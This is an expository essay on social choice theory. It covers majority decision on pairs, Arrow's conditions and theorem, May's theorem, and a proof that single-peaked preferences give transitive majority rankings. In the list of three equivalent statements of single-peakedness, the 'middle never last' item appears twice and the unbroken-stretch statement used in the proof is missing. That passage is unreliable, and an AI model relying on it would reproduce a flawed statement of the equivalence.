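# Majority decision on pairs as a social welfare function: when it yields an ordering and why it is independent of irrelevant alternatives

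## Preferences, social orderings and Arrow's conditions

Majority decision on pairs is a method for turning the rankings of several voters into one ranking for the group. For any two alternatives x and y, x counts as socially at least as good as y when at least as many voters strictly prefer x to y as strictly prefer y to x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull with an early proposal of this method. Today it belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions from their members' votes, preferences or judgments.

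A majority count always gives a result for each pair of alternatives, but whether those results form a ranking depends on the voters' own rankings. Most of the few terms needed to state this problem exactly come from the economist Kenneth Arrow.

### Rankings, profiles and rules

A preference here records only whether a voter ranks x above y, ranks y above x, or finds them equally good, not how strongly the voter feels. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he gave his rules no information about intensity. As Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, with such preferences one cannot even say that a person prefers a to b more than she prefers c to d.

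The basic relation is weak preference, written x R y, which means that the voter finds x at least as good as y. Strict preference, x P y, holds when x R y but not y R x. Indifference, x I y, holds when x R y and y R x. For example, if a voter likes x best and finds y and z equally good, then x P y, x P z and y I z.

A relation R is complete if, for any two alternatives x and y, x R y or y R x or both. It is transitive if x R y and y R z together imply x R z. A weak order is a complete and transitive relation, which ranks the alternatives from best to worst and may contain ties. A strict order is a weak order without ties. The strict order with x first, y second and z third is written x y z. Three alternatives allow six strict orders. *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) lists seven more rankings with ties: three with a tie for first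 place, three with a tie for last, and one in which all three alternatives tie.

A profile is a list giving one ranking for each voter. For example, (x y z, x y z, z y x) is a profile for three voters, two of whom agree. The domain is the set of rankings that voters may have. If the domain is unrestricted, each of three voters may hold any of the 13 weak orders of x, y and z, so there are 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). If they may hold only x y z or z y x, there are eight. Some writers instead use "domain" for the set of admissible profiles, which also lets them restrict which combinations of rankings can occur.

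A social welfare function is a rule that assigns a weak order to every profile in its domain. On the domain containing only x y z and z y x, majority decision among three voters is one, because at least two of the three must agree and the majority relation simply copies their ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein give other small examples. One rule orders the alternatives by how many voters put each of them first; another ignores the voters altogether and returns the same fixed ranking every time. (They dislike the name "social welfare function", since the concept has little to do with welfare in the everyday sense.)

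Definitions of a social welfare function differ on whether its output must be a weak order. Arrow requires this, and so do Holliday and Kelley (2021) in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, who call a procedure whose output may be any relation a collective choice rule. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, require only that the output be complete. Majority decision automatically meets this looser definition, but it meets Arrow's only on some domains, where that must be proved.

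### The Condorcet cycle

Three voters are enough to produce the failure. Suppose their rankings are x y z, y z x and z x y, each of which is transitive. The pairwise counts are as follows.

| Pair | Voter 1 (x y z) | Voter 2 (y z x) | Voter 3 (z x y) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | y | x | x wins, 2 to 1 |
| y against z | y | y | z | y wins, 2 to 1 |
| z against x | x | z | z | z wins, 2 to 1 |

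The group therefore has x P y, y P z and z P x, which is called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet. It is not an ordering, because x R y and y R z would require x R z, but a majority strictly prefers z to x. Any weak order of three alternatives has at least one alternative with nothing above it, whereas here every alternative has another above it. Whichever one the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the alternative above it.

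A cycle is also different from a tie. A three-way tie is a weak order, and counting first places produces one on this profile because each alternative comes first once. Holliday and Kelley observe that any rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and avoids strict cycles must leave x, y and z tied or unranked here. Majority decision also treats voters and alternatives alike, but it produces three strict wins that form a cycle.

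A majority cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, matters in practice when a committee votes in stages. Suppose the committee first compares x with y and y with z, then votes between the winners. The winners are x and y, and x then beats y. If it starts instead with x against z and y against z, the winners are z and y, and y then beats z. The voters' preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the first pairs determined the outcome. In 1973 the economist Charles Plott formalized the requirement that the outcome not depend on such choices, calling it path independence. Arrow had already appealed to something like it in 1963 as a reason for wanting social preferences to be transitive.

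### Arrow's conditions and his theorem

Condorcet had studied one method. Arrow listed properties that a method might have and asked which methods have them all. In the form now standard there are five conditions on a rule:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every profile of weak orders.
- *Social ordering.* That result is always a weak order.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every voter strictly prefers x to y, then x is strictly above y socially.
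- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).* If each voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the social ranking of x against y is the same in both.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no voter whose strict preferences always become strict social preferences, whatever the others think.

IIA is the least obvious of the five conditions. Consider the cycle profile (x y z, y z x, z x y) and the profile (y x z, z x y, y z x). In both, the first voter ranks x above z and the other two rank z above x. IIA therefore requires the same social ranking of x and z in both profiles, even though the voters have changed where they rank y. Majority decision satisfies this requirement, since z beats x by two to one each time. Yet it produces a cycle from the first profile and the ordering y z x from the second, so the social ranking of one pair does not determine whether the whole relation is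 transitive.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, at least two. Majority decision satisfies four of them. It accepts any profile. An alternative that every voter strictly prefers to another beats it by all votes to none. The result for a pair depends only on how voters rank those two alternatives. With two or more voters and an unrestricted domain, no single voter's preferences always prevail. It fails the fifth condition, social ordering. Livson and Prokopenko generalize this failure by proving that any rule meeting the other four conditions must, at some profile, produce a cycle through all the alternatives. Their definition of a cycle requires only one strict step and allows ties in the others.

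Once unrestricted domain is dropped, the other conditions need to be re-examined, especially non-dictatorship. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Arrow's theorem gives the example of a committee of three that includes Zelig, who adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest to him. At least one other member always shares his preferences, so his strict preferences always prevail under majority decision. He therefore counts as a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he only follows others. To satisfy non-dictatorship, a restricted set of profiles must keep enough variety for each voter to lose sometimes.

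Arrow required an unrestricted domain because people may not know the voters' tastes when they choose the rule, so it has to work for any tastes the voters might have. He also accepted that firm knowledge about tastes can justify a smaller domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie, each known to care only about the size of their own slice, so the rule doesn't have to handle someone who wants less.

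### Three levels of consistency

Another response is to replace full transitivity with one of two standard weaker requirements. A relation is quasi-transitive if its strict part P is transitive, so that x P y and y P z imply x P z, while indifference need not be transitive. It is acyclic if no chain of alternatives, each strictly better than the next, leads back to its starting point. Transitivity implies quasi-transitivity, which implies acyclicity. Neither converse holds, and majority decision can produce counterexamples to both.

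| Profile | Majority relation | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| x y z, x y z, z y x | x P y, y P z, x P z | transitive |
| z x y, y z x | x I y, y I z, z P x | quasi-transitive |
| x y z, x y z, y z x, z x y | x P y, y P z, x I z | acyclic |
| x y z, y z x, z x y | x P y, y P z, z P x | none |

In the two-voter profile, x ties with y and y ties with z, yet both voters prefer z to x. Transitivity fails because x R y and y R z hold but x R z does not. The strict part is still transitive because it contains only the pair z P x. Individual preferences can have this structure too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. No drinker can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but the first and last cups taste very different.

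The four-voter profile is the Condorcet cycle plus a second voter who ranks x y z. The added vote turns the loss of x to z into a two-two tie, which removes the strict cycle. Quasi-transitivity still fails, since x P y and y P z hold but x P z does not. A fifth voter with the same ranking would break the tie and give the full ranking x y z.

Acyclicity is enough for a best choice to exist in any finite set. If we start at any alternative and keep moving to a strictly better one, the moves must end, because there is no cycle. The outcome can still depend on the order of voting, however. In the four-voter case, x alone is best among the three alternatives, but if the committee first eliminates y in a vote against x, it is left with a tie between x and z. Plott showed that quasi-transitivity, together with completeness, prevents this by guaranteeing path independence. Only transitivity gives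 a ranking, in which two alternatives that are each level with a third are also level with each other.

Weakening the consistency requirement does not help much, though, if the domain stays unrestricted. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that a quasi-transitive rule meeting Arrow's other conditions must be an oligarchy, in which some group gets its way whenever its members agree and each member can block any strict social preference that goes against their own. Holliday and Kelley cite a related 1977 result by Blau and Deb for acyclic rules that satisfy IIA, treat the alternatives alike and never count added support against an alternative. Under such a rule, some voter has a veto if there are at least as many alternatives as voters. Restricting the domain looks more promising, at least for anyone who wants to keep majority decision.

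### From Condorcet to Sen

Condorcet published the paradox in 1785, in an essay on probability and majority decisions in which he also advocated pairwise majority voting. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered parts of the subject in the nineteenth century, but modern work starts with the Scottish economist Duncan Black. In 1948 Black showed that cycles disappear when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, which means roughly that the alternatives lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. Arrow, who had found his impossibility theorem as a graduate student, published his book containing it in 1951. Igersheim's *Duncan Black and group decision-making* quotes an earlier historian who called the priority dispute between Black and Arrow "bitter and unresolved". Other economists then found more kinds of preferences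 that rule out cycles, and Amartya Sen's *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (1966) brought these and Black's under one more general condition.

Holliday and Kelley doubt that results of this kind offer a practical escape from Arrow's theorem. They argue that no democracy could write into its constitution that all ballots are void whenever they jointly fail some mathematical test. That seems right as an objection to using majority decision with a restricted domain as a complete electoral system. But a committee or an electorate may have preferences of the required kind without being constitutionally obliged to, and then majority decision gives a ranking that meets Arrow's remaining conditions, provided no voter is always on the winning side. We therefore need to determine on which profiles the majority relation is a weak order, so that majority decision qualifies as a social welfare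 function.

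## How weak majority decision compares two alternatives

Weak majority decision compares x with y using only the number p of voters who strictly prefer x to y and the number q who strictly prefer y to x. Then x R y if and only if p ≥ q. The remaining e voters are indifferent, so the group has n = p + q + e members.

Jain (2021), in *Domain Conditions and Social Rationality*, defines the method by these strict counts. Arrow and Sen counted weak preferences, so that x R y holds when at least as many voters find x at least as good as y as find y at least as good as x. Both definitions give the same relation, because an indifferent voter finds each alternative at least as good as the other and so adds one to each side. With e indifferent voters, the test becomes p + e ≥ q + e, and e cancels. If five voters prefer x, three prefer y and four are indifferent, the strict counts are 5 and 3 and the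 weak counts are 9 and 7, so x leads by two either way.

We can also write this test by scoring each voter 1 for preferring x, −1 for preferring y and 0 for indifference. Then x R y holds when the scores add up to zero or more. Or we can split each indifferent voter's vote equally between x and y. Then x R y holds when x has at least half of all the votes, because p + e/2 ≥ n/2 reduces to p ≥ q. In every version only p − q matters, so a voter who prefers x and a voter who prefers y cancel out. Bergstrom (2022), in *When are there Condorcet winners despite "extremist" preferences?*, uses this to simplify profiles by removing pairs of voters who disagree about every pair of alternatives, which changes no majority result.

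Since x P y means x R y and not y R x, it holds exactly when p > q, and x I y holds exactly when p = q. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow defines x P y more briefly as not y R x. The two definitions are equivalent for majority decision, because p > q whenever q ≥ p fails.

The relation is complete for every profile, because either p ≥ q, which gives x R y, or q ≥ p, which gives y R x. An alternative also ranks at least as high as itself, since both counts are then 0. The relation would be complete even if the voters' own preferences were intransitive, because each count concerns a single pair.

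R can fail to be transitive even though it is defined using ≥, which is transitive on numbers, because R compares a separate two numbers for each pair of alternatives. If every alternative had one fixed score and R compared the scores, R would be transitive. But the number of voters who prefer y to x can differ from the number who prefer y to z, which makes a Condorcet cycle possible.

### Relative and absolute majorities

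Weak majority decision compares p, the number of voters who prefer x to y, with q, the number who prefer y to x. The absolute majority relation instead compares each number with half of all n voters. Under this relation, x beats y if p > n/2, y beats x if q > n/2, and otherwise the two tie. It is also complete, since p and q cannot both exceed n/2.

Suppose that 2 voters out of 100 prefer x, 1 prefers y and 97 are indifferent. Weak majority decision ranks x above y because more voters prefer x than prefer y. Under the absolute majority relation, x would need 51 votes to rank above y, so x and y tie. The table compares the two relations on this and other divisions of 100 voters.

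| Prefer x | Prefer y | Indifferent | Weak majority relation | Absolute majority relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 0 | x above y | x above y |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | tie | tie |
| 2 | 1 | 97 | x above y | tie |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | x above y | tie |
| 51 | 0 | 49 | x above y | x above y |

The two relations never rank a pair in opposite ways. If p is more than half of n, then q must be less than half, so every absolute win is also a win under weak majority decision. The only difference is that the absolute relation has more ties. When nobody is indifferent, both relations rank the pair the same way, because then q = n − p, and p > q exactly when p > n/2.

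The absolute relation is hard to accept in the fourth row, where the alternatives tie even though half the group prefers x and nobody prefers y. Weak majority decision ranks x above y whenever at least one voter prefers x and none prefers y. But anyone who thinks that two people out of a hundred should not settle a matter for the rest will find the third row more troubling.

Under the absolute relation, whether x has enough supporters does not depend on the other voters' preferences. Under weak majority decision it does, because x with two supporters wins against one opponent, ties against two and loses against three. Jain therefore treats the strict majority rules, which require support from more than some fixed fraction of all voters, separately from the method of majority decision. The strict majority rules are simple games, in which the outcome depends only on whether the supporters form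 a winning coalition.

Arrow and Sen used the weak majority relation, and Black used the absolute one. Duggan (2016), in *Preference exclusions for social rationality*, calls them relative and simple majority, respectively. But "simple majority" is also the usual name for the weak relation, including in the theorem below, so checking an author's definition is safer than relying on the name. Arrow first described the method informally in 1950, saying that one alternative is preferred if "a majority of the community" prefers it. His example was the three-voter cycle, where nobody is indifferent, so he didn't need to say which majority he meant. The distinction matters when preferences have flat stretches, where a voter finds several alternatives equally good, because the two relations can then differ in how consistent they are.

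### May's theorem

A group could also choose between two alternatives by giving some members extra votes, requiring two-thirds support for a change, or insisting on unanimity. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that a few conditions rule out every method except weak majority decision.

Each voter i casts a vote Dᵢ, which is 1 for x, −1 for y or 0 for indifference. May required a rule f to assign exactly one result to every list of votes D₁, …, Dₙ: 1 if x wins, −1 if y wins and 0 for a tie. He also imposed three conditions on f.

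- *Anonymity.* If the voters exchange votes among themselves, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality.* If every vote is reversed, so is the result: f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ). A tie remains a tie.
- *Positive responsiveness.* If x wins or ties, and one voter then moves towards x while the others stay put, x wins. The move may be from y to indifference, from indifference to x, or all the way from y to x.

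According to the theorem, weak majority decision is the only rule that meets them all. For a group of three, this excludes all but one of about 7.6 trillion possible rules. Each member has three possible votes, so there are 27 possible lists of votes, and a rule may assign any of three results to each list, which makes 3²⁷ possible rules.

Weak majority decision meets the conditions. The counts p and q do not depend on who cast which vote. Reversing every vote swaps p and q, which reverses the result. If one voter moves towards x, p − q rises by one or two, so a difference that was zero or more becomes positive.

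The converse is harder to prove. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) sets out May's proof for an arbitrary rule f that meets the conditions.

First, anonymity makes f depend only on the counts p and q. Any two lists with the same p and q contain the same votes in a different order, so f must give them the same result.

Next, suppose p = q. If f made x the winner, then by neutrality y would win once every vote was reversed. But reversing the votes only swaps p and q, which are equal, so the counts stay the same and x must still win, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a win for y, so the result is a tie.

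If x leads by one vote, so that p = q + 1, changing one of x's supporters to indifference makes the counts equal and the result a tie, as we have just shown. When that voter supports x again, x wins by positive responsiveness. If x leads by two, the same change reduces the lead to one, where x already wins, and by positive responsiveness x still wins when the voter's support is restored. Repeating this step covers every larger lead, so x wins whenever p > q. If q > p, reversing all the votes gives x the lead and therefore the win, so by neutrality y wins the original vote.

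This argument uses indifference to move one vote at a time. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, note that the theorem also holds when no voter is ever indifferent. The proof then needs a small change if n is odd, because there is no tied list to start from. Suppose that x leads by one vote but does not win. If all the votes are reversed, x trails by one, and by neutrality x wins or ties. If one of y's supporters then switches to x, x leads by one again, and positive responsiveness makes x the winner, which contradicts the supposition.

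The range of profiles matters more when n is even. Horan and colleagues consider a group without indifferent voters and exclude profiles in which the votes are equal, so the possible leads are 2, 4, 6 and so on. On this domain, a rule that declares a winner only if the lead is more than two, and otherwise declares a tie, also meets all of May's conditions. It fails to respond only where one switch would turn a deficit of two into an equal split, which the domain excludes. To restore the theorem, Horan and colleagues strengthen positive responsiveness so that it also covers several voters moving at once. Restricting preferences may make majority decision transitive, but it can also allow other rules to meet May's conditions.

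### Rules that break one condition

None of May's conditions is redundant. For each one, there is a rule that fails it and meets the others.

If one voter's ballot counts twice, the rule is still neutral and responsive, but it is not anonymous. When two voters disagree, the one with the double vote decides the result, so the result changes if they exchange ballots. Dictatorship also violates anonymity, but it violates responsiveness too if voters can be indifferent. When the dictator is indifferent, the result is a tie, and another voter's move towards x does not break it.

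Hansen uses a two-thirds rule as an example of a rule that is not neutral. Alternative x wins if p > 2q, the alternatives tie if p = 2q, and y wins otherwise. With 60 votes for x and 40 for y, y wins, and if everyone reverses their vote, y still wins. The rule is anonymous, and it is also positively responsive, because any move towards x raises p or lowers q and so breaks a tie in x's favour. Such a bias can be deliberate, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a jury, where the presumption of innocence justifies treating the two verdicts differently.

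A unanimity rule, under which x or y wins only if every voter prefers it, violates positive responsiveness. If several voters are all indifferent and one of them comes to prefer x, the result is still a tie. Llamazares studied rules between simple majority and unanimity, under which an alternative wins only if its lead exceeds a number fixed in advance. These rules violate positive responsiveness for the same reason when that number is at least one.

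The absolute majority relation also violates positive responsiveness. With 2 voters for x, 1 for y and 97 indifferent, it gives a tie, and the tie persists if one more voter moves to x. The relation is anonymous and neutral, so positive responsiveness is the only one of May's conditions that separates it from weak majority decision. Anyone who uses May's theorem to defend the weak relation must therefore defend the requirement that a single vote always break a tie, even when nearly everyone is indifferent. This is stronger than requiring that extra support never hurt an alternative, a condition that the absolute relation also meets.

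### More than two alternatives

May thought that his theorem also covered larger sets of alternatives, because the group's preferences on each pair would determine the overall pattern of choice. In a passage that Hansen quotes, Arrow objected that this is true only if the group's preferences are transitive. In a Condorcet cycle of three alternatives, the group's choices from pairs do not settle what it should choose from all three. Arrow added that with more than two alternatives, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting and summing ranks.

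Horan and colleagues confirm that, when voters have strict preferences, every strict scoring rule can disagree with the majority about a pair of alternatives. A strict scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each position, with more for higher positions, and selects the alternative with the highest total. Summing ranks is one such rule. They cite a seven-voter profile, due to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, on which all strict scoring rules disagree with the majority about the same pair.

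| Ranking | Number of voters |
|---|---|
| y x z | 3 |
| x z y | 2 |
| x y z | 1 |
| z y x | 1 |

Both x and y come first three times, but x comes second three times and last once, while y comes second twice and last twice. Since a second place is worth more than a last place, x has more points than y whatever the exact values, and it also has more points than z. Yet four of the seven voters prefer y to x, so if z drops out, every strict scoring rule selects y. The earlier result therefore depended on the presence of z, even though z was not selected.

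IIA lets us apply May's theorem to each pair when there are more than two alternatives. Suppose that a rule accepts every profile of weak orders, gives a complete but not necessarily transitive social relation, and satisfies IIA together with anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness on each pair. Fix two alternatives, x and y. By IIA, the social ranking of x against y depends only on which voters prefer x, which prefer y and which are indifferent. Arrow described every method that meets this condition as, in a generalized sense, a type of voting. On this pair, the rule is therefore one of May's functions f, with a vote of 1, −1 or 0 from each person. Exchanging the voters' rankings exchanges their votes, and swapping x and y in every ranking reverses the votes. All of May's conditions therefore hold for f, and by his theorem x R y if and only if p ≥ q. Since x and y were arbitrary,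 the social relation is the weak majority relation on every pair.

This also gives a short route to a result like Arrow's. If we further require the social relation to be a weak order, no rule remains, because the only candidate produces a cycle on the three-voter profile. Bergstrom credits May with this observation but, in stating it briefly, leaves out positive responsiveness and says that equal treatment of voters and alternatives, together with IIA, already yields pairwise majority voting. Those conditions are not enough, because a rule that declares every pair tied also satisfies them.

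Horan and colleagues also generalize May's theorem, to rules that choose a set of winners instead of ranking all the alternatives. They replace IIA with a condition from John Nash's theory of bargaining, under which removing alternatives that were not chosen leaves the choice unchanged. They consider strict preferences for which some alternative beats every other in a pairwise majority vote, and adapt May's conditions to this setting. The only rule that meets all the conditions chooses that alternative. On most domains that are even slightly larger, no rule meets them all. Dasgupta and Maskin's *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) also extends May's result, for preferences restricted enough that majority decision is transitive.

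### The majority preference as a representative

These arguments are persuasive only to someone who accepts neutrality and IIA. Bhattacharya and Gravel (2021), in *Is the preference of the majority representative?*, note that May recognized that their appeal was unclear once there are more than two alternatives. They instead defend majority preference on the ground that it represents individual preferences as a median represents a set of numbers. The median minimizes the sum of the absolute differences between itself and the numbers, and they show that a majority relation minimizes the total distance between itself and the voters' preferences.

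This requires a way to measure the distance between two relations. The best-known measure, the Kemeny distance, counts the ordered pairs that belong to one relation but not to the other. The strict orders x y z and y x z are at distance 2, because (x, y) belongs only to the first and (y, x) only to the second. Bhattacharya and Gravel allow any measure that gives each ordered pair its own positive weight and adds up the weights of the pairs on which the relations differ. A disagreement about two very different policies may then count more than a disagreement about two similar ones.

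With such a measure, we can find the closest relation one ordered pair at a time. Suppose the weight of (x, y) is w. If the social relation includes x R y, it differs from the q voters who strictly prefer y, which adds wq to the total distance. If it leaves out x R y, it differs from the p + e voters who find x at least as good as y, which adds w(p + e). Whatever the weight, including x R y therefore adds less when p + e > q, leaving it out adds less when p + e < q, and both add the same amount when p + e = q.

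This test compares the number of weak preferences with half of the whole group, so it does not always agree with weak majority decision. If no voter is indifferent, p + e ≥ q reduces to p ≥ q, and the weak majority relation minimizes the total distance, though when the votes on a pair are equal, other relations do so too, some of them incomplete. In the example with 97 indifferent voters, however, the closest relation is a tie. A tie between x and y has a total Kemeny distance of 3, because it differs on one ordered pair from each of the three voters who are not indifferent. Ranking x strictly above y has a total distance of 99, because it differs on one ordered pair from each of the 97 indifferent voters and on two from the voter who prefers y. So when voters are indifferent, Bhattacharya and Gravel's argument supports the absolute majority relation. That makes sense if the aim is to describe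 the group, since a group in which almost everybody is indifferent is well described as indifferent. If the aim is to reach a decision, it seems more reasonable to let the three voters who have a preference decide.

The argument also depends on the choice of distance. Bhattacharya and Gravel require that when one relation is a compromise between two others, the distance between those two equals the sum of their distances to the compromise. A relation is a compromise between two others if it contains every ordered pair that both contain and none that both leave out. They prove that the distances with this property are exactly the weighted sums described above. They also prove conversely that if a distance lacks the property, then for any even number of voters, and any large enough odd number, there is some profile on which a majority relation is not the closest.

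Under Spearman's distance, which is based on differences in rank, the distances to and from an intermediate order need not add up to the full distance. The order y x z lies between x y z and z y x. By the Kemeny distance, the step from x y z to y x z is 2 and the step from there to z y x is 4, which add up to the full distance of 6. Spearman's distance is the square root of the summed squares of the rank differences, so the steps are about 1.41 and 2.45, but the full distance is only 2.83. Someone who thinks a large change in a ranking should count for less than the sum of the smaller changes that make it up has a reason to prefer a measure of this kind, and so to reject the defence of majority preference. Adding up disagreements pair by pair already assumes much of what IIA requires, namely that x and y can be compared without considering where z stands.

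Bhattacharya and Gravel search among all relations, including those that are not orderings. The table illustrates the effect with the Kemeny distance from each voter in the three-voter cycle profile to three possible social relations.

| Social relation | Voter 1 (x y z) | Voter 2 (y z x) | Voter 3 (z x y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority cycle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Ordering x y z | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
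| Three-way tie | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

On this measure, the cycle is closer to the three voters' preferences than any ordering is. The relation that best represents those preferences therefore cannot rank the alternatives, and getting a ranking requires restricting the preferences themselves.

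## Single-peaked preferences and the proof of transitivity

The oldest restriction of this kind applies when the alternatives lie along a line, such as a scale of cost, temperature or political position. An axis is a left-to-right arrangement of the alternatives that is the same for all voters. A voter's peak is their favourite alternative. A voter's strict order is single-peaked on the axis if, of any two alternatives on the same side of the peak, the voter prefers the one nearer to the peak.

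The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who must agree on how hot to make a shared pot of porridge. Papa bear ranks hot first, then warm, then cold. Mama bear has the opposite ranking. Baby bear likes warm porridge best and prefers hot to cold, since hot porridge will cool. All three rankings are single-peaked when the options are arranged from cold to warm to hot, although Papa and Mama disagree about every pair.

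The definition does not restrict how a voter ranks alternatives on opposite sides of the peak. Baby bear could have preferred cold to hot and still had a single-peaked ranking. Only the order of the alternatives along the axis matters, so a voter whose favourite budget is 2 million may prefer 40 million to 1 million.

Any one strict order is single-peaked on some axis, because we can arrange the alternatives from left to right in that order, which puts the peak at the left end. The condition is restrictive only when the same axis must work for every voter. No axis works for all three voters in the Condorcet cycle, whose orders are x y z, y z x and z x y. Each alternative is last for one of them, so whichever one we put in the middle, some voter ranks it below both of its neighbours.

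An axis that looks natural may not fit the voters' preferences. Arrow illustrated the voting paradox with proposals in Congress for federal aid to education, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. These seem to run from less aid to more. But a member who supports parochial schools might prefer no aid to a law that leaves them out, and so rank the middle option last. If a third of the members think this way, a third always prefer less aid to more, and a third rank aid to public schools only as their first choice and no aid as their last, majority decision produces a Condorcet cycle.

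### Three ways to state the condition

For a strict order on a fixed axis, the following statements are equivalent.

- *Peak.* Of any two alternatives on the same side of the favourite, the voter prefers the nearer one.
- *Middle never last.* Of any three alternatives, the voter never ranks the middle one last.
- *Middle never last.* Of any three alternatives, the voter never ranks the middle one last.

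*The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited* (Puppe, 2016) defines preferences as single-peaked when the alternatives a voter ranks above any given one form an unbroken stretch of the left-to-right order. An exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein puts the condition on the middle alternative instead. It has three political positions, left, middle and right, and nobody ranks the middle position last.

We prove the equivalence by deriving each statement from the one before it, and the first from the last. Suppose that the voter's order meets the peak condition, and take three alternatives a, b and c from left to right. The voter prefers b to c if the peak is at b or to its left, and prefers b to a if the peak is to the right of b, so b is not last of the three in either case.

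Now suppose that the middle of any three alternatives is never last, but that the alternatives better than some w leave a gap on the axis. Then some y in the gap lies between two alternatives, x and z, that are better than w. Since y is either w or worse than w, the voter prefers both x and z to y. So y is the middle of the three and also last, which contradicts the assumption.

Finally, suppose that the alternatives a voter prefers to any given one always form an unbroken stretch. Let a and b be on the same side of the peak, with a nearer to it. If the voter preferred b to a, the alternatives better than a would include both b and the peak but not a, which lies between them. This would break the stretch, so the voter must prefer a to b.

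The condition on the middle alternative must hold with the same axis for every three alternatives. Voters' orders can violate it even if every set of three contains an alternative that no voter ranks last. For example, two voters might have the orders w x y z and w z y x. Among x, y and z, neither voter ranks y last, and in every other set of three, neither ranks w last. An axis would therefore need y between x and z, w between x and y, and w between y and z. This is impossible because x and z would be on opposite sides of y, and w would have to be on both sides.

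The two voters' preferences are not single-peaked on any axis, because the voters rank x, y and z in opposite orders, with y in the middle, yet both prefer a fourth alternative, w, to y. Ballester and Haeringer proved that a profile of strict orders is single-peaked on some axis exactly when no two voters fit this pattern and every set of three alternatives contains one that no voter ranks last among the three (as described in *Arrow on domain conditions*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno 2019).

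### Counting the orders

For m alternatives, 2^(m−1) strict orders are single-peaked on a given axis. *Sign representation of single-peaked preferences and Bruhat orders* (Zhan, 2022) derives this number by building each order from the top. The voter's best k alternatives always form an unbroken stretch of the axis, so the next-best must be just to the left or right of that stretch. We can therefore describe an order by its peak and a list of m − 1 steps, each to the left or right.

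The list of steps also determines the peak. Every alternative to the left of the peak enters the order by a left step, so the peak of an order with two left steps is the third alternative from the left. Conversely, every list of m − 1 steps gives a single-peaked order. Each step can go left or right, so there are 2^(m−1) lists and the same number of single-peaked orders. For four alternatives, there are eight.

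| Peak | Single-peaked orders | Steps from the peak (L = left, R = right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | RRR |
| 2 | 2 1 3 4; 2 3 1 4; 2 3 4 1 | LRR; RLR; RRL |
| 3 | 3 2 1 4; 3 2 4 1; 3 4 2 1 | LLR; LRL; RLL |
| 4 | 4 3 2 1 | LLL |

An order with its peak at the i-th alternative is determined by which i − 1 of the m − 1 steps go left, so the number of such orders is the binomial coefficient C(m−1, i−1). For m = 4 this gives 1, 3, 3 and 1. A peak at either end fixes the rest of the voter's ranking, while a peak near the centre allows the most rankings.

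We can also count single-peaked orders from the bottom. The last alternative must be at one end of the axis, since any other lies between two alternatives and can't be ranked below both. After we remove it, the last of the remaining alternatives must again be at an end. There are two choices each time until only one alternative is left, which again gives 2^(m−1) orders.

The share of strict orders that are single-peaked on a given axis shrinks rapidly as the number of alternatives grows. It is four of the six orders of three alternatives and eight of the 24 orders of four, but only 512 of the 3,628,800 orders of ten. Even so, two voters with single-peaked orders can disagree completely, as with 1 2 3 4 and 4 3 2 1. Puppe notes that no axis allows more than one such pair of opposite orders. The last alternative in a single-peaked order is always at an end of the axis, and it is the peak of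 the opposite order. Both peaks in an opposite pair must therefore be at the ends, and only one single-peaked order has its peak at each end.

### Why majorities cannot cycle

Suppose that the number of voters is odd and that each has a strict order that is single-peaked on the same axis. No pair can tie, so one alternative in each pair beats the other, meaning that more than half the voters prefer it. If the majority relation were not transitive, there would be alternatives x, y and z for which x beats y and y beats z but x does not beat z. Then z would beat x, which would complete a cycle. We therefore only need to rule out cycles of three alternatives.

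Let a, b and c be any three alternatives, listed from left to right. Since no voter ranks b last, only four orders of the three are possible: a b c, b a c, b c a and c b a. Only voters with the order a b c prefer a to b, and only voters with the order c b a prefer c to b. These two groups don't overlap, so at most one of them can contain more than half the voters. This leaves three cases.

- More than half the voters have the order a b c. They win all three votes, and the majority relation is a b c.
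- More than half the voters have the order c b a. The majority relation is then c b a.
- Neither group contains more than half the voters. Then a does not beat b and c does not beat b. Since there are no ties, b beats both. The majority relation is b a c if a beats c, and b c a if c beats a.

None of these is a cycle. Since a, b and c could be any three alternatives, the majority relation is a strict order of the whole set.

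The odd number of voters matters in the last case, because with an even number exactly half of them could have the order a b c, and a and b would tie.

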